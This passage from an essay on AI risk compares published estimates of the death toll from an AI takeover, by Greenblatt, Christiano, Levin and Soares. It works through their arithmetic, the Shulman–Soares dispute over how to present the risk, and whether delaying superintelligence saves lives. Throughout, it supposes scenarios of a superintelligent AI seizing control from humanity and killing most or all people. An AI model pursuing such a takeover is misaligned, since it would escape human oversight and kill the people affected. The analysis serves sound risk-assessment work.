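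Another participant in that discussion first estimated a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that everyone would die in that case. Together, these estimates imply a 33% chance that a takeover would cause extinction. When someone asked why the 50% was so high, the participant said it felt more like a third that day, and later lowered it to 20% in an edit.

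Levin calculates that a takeover would kill far more people, about 89% on average, because he thinks a superintelligence would kill either very few people or nearly everyone. Hospitals, power grids and armies keep deaths down during a disaster until they fail, and then deaths can rise suddenly. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

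The comparison with airliners is weak because all the passengers on a plane are in the same crash. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that extinction needs a separate explanation from mass death, since people live in many places and conditions, and some may adapt. The Black Death, for example, killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population. Unlike a plague, an AI that wanted everyone dead could search for survivors, so Levin's argument is stronger for deliberate killing than for deaths that happen as a side effect.

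His 89% also depends on an assumption that is easy to miss. Without assuming a takeover, he gives a 29% chance that a superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny captive population, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. We can reproduce his conditional figure if the 8% of cases in the middle kill half of humanity on average and no takeover kills fewer than 1%:

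(29 + 4) / (29 + 8) ≈ 0.89

But some takeovers might kill almost no one. If these made up 13 of the 63 percentage points, the expected toll would fall to 33/50, or 66%. Levin's estimate therefore depends partly on which outcomes he counts as takeovers.

Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that building a superintelligence with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Soares was a little more cautious in an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, saying that if anyone builds a superintelligence, the most likely result is that literally everybody dies. This estimate assumes only that someone builds a superintelligence, not that it takes over, so it also includes Soares's view that people would lose control of it. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he said he wasn't arguing with high confidence against a small future for humanity in an alien zoo,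 on a computer made from a spare asteroid, or even around a star of its own. He is more certain that humanity would lose nearly everything than that every human mind would disappear.

| Estimate | What it assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2025 | A takeover | 25% chance of extinction, 50% expected deaths |
| Christiano, 2023 | A takeover | About 50% chance that billions die |
| Levin, 2026 | A takeover | 89% expected deaths |
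| Soares | Someone builds a superintelligence | Everyone's death is the most likely result |
| Christiano, 2023 | No particular outcome | 11% chance that a takeover kills most people |
| Levin, 2026 | No takeover in particular | 29% chance that everyone or nearly everyone dies |

### Whether the difference matters

In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt says people should act in much the same way whether they expect a takeover to kill 25% of people or 90%. Simple arithmetic partly supports this. A policy that lowered the chance of a takeover by one percentage point would save 20 million lives on average at the lower figure and 72 million at the higher one, and either would justify an enormous effort.

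Christiano agrees that the exact figure matters little, since he finds a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of billions of deaths unacceptable. He also cares whether humanity builds a flourishing civilisation. A note in the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* gives a takeover about a 50% chance of killing billions, but says that allowing a takeover would probably be a mistake even if it didn't kill billions.

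Shulman answered Soares that most people care much more about whether they and their families will die than about distant galaxies. He was also worried because Soares cares mainly about the long-run future, and telling people that they will almost certainly die is a good way to get them to help protect it. Shulman thought Soares should therefore check the claim as carefully as he would if it were inconvenient. Similarly, he said, climate activists shouldn't say that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone.

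Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. He admitted that he hadn't thought deeply about the question, because he mainly aimed to make the future of the universe wonderful. But he said that nearly every outcome he could foresee involved something he would plainly call death. He pointed out that people who believe in an afterlife still warn their friends about deadly dangers without adding that death may not be the end. He also doubted that most people would, on reflection, care mainly about themselves and their loved ones.

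Shulman's argument is stronger. A person deciding how worried to be wants to know whether her children will be alive, and "probably, but under an AI's control" is a very different answer from "no". The comparison with the afterlife doesn't help Soares much, because people on a protected Earth would still be alive in the ordinary sense. Soares's answer is more reasonable if the likely outcome is a stored brain scan that aliens might buy one day.

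The word "doom" often hides this difference. *Varieties of doom* argues that people seem to agree more than they do because they use the word for several separate outcomes. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, about 80% of the 21 people who answered didn't count losing control to AI as doom if people otherwise lived well. Twelve people estimated the chance of mass deaths from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as people at most kinds of thinking, and their median was 15%. The sample is far too small to show what people in general believe, but it shows that two people can give the same chance of doom and mean different things.

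One commenter on the poll thought it 60% likely that AI would eventually take control from people, but only 15% likely that it would cause mass deaths. The commenter was willing to accept quite a high chance of losing control, partly because the AI might end poverty and ageing. For someone with these views, the number of deaths affects whether to build the AI.

In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that holding off on superintelligence for the foreseeable future is the best way to protect both people alive now and the future. This is less obvious if a friendly superintelligence could save many of the people who would die during the wait.

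Suppose such an AI could prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year. Waiting ten years would then lose 600 million lives. If the delay also made a takeover 20 percentage points less likely, the lives it saved would depend on how deadly a takeover would be:

| Share of people a takeover would kill | Lives saved by less risk of takeover | Lives lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|
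| 25% | 400 million | 600 million |
| 50% | 800 million | 600 million |
| 89% | 1.4 billion | 600 million |

Someone who counted only the lives of people now alive would therefore reject the delay at 25% but accept it at Greenblatt's 50%. Someone who thought that losing control of humanity's future was in itself as bad as billions of deaths would accept it in all three cases.
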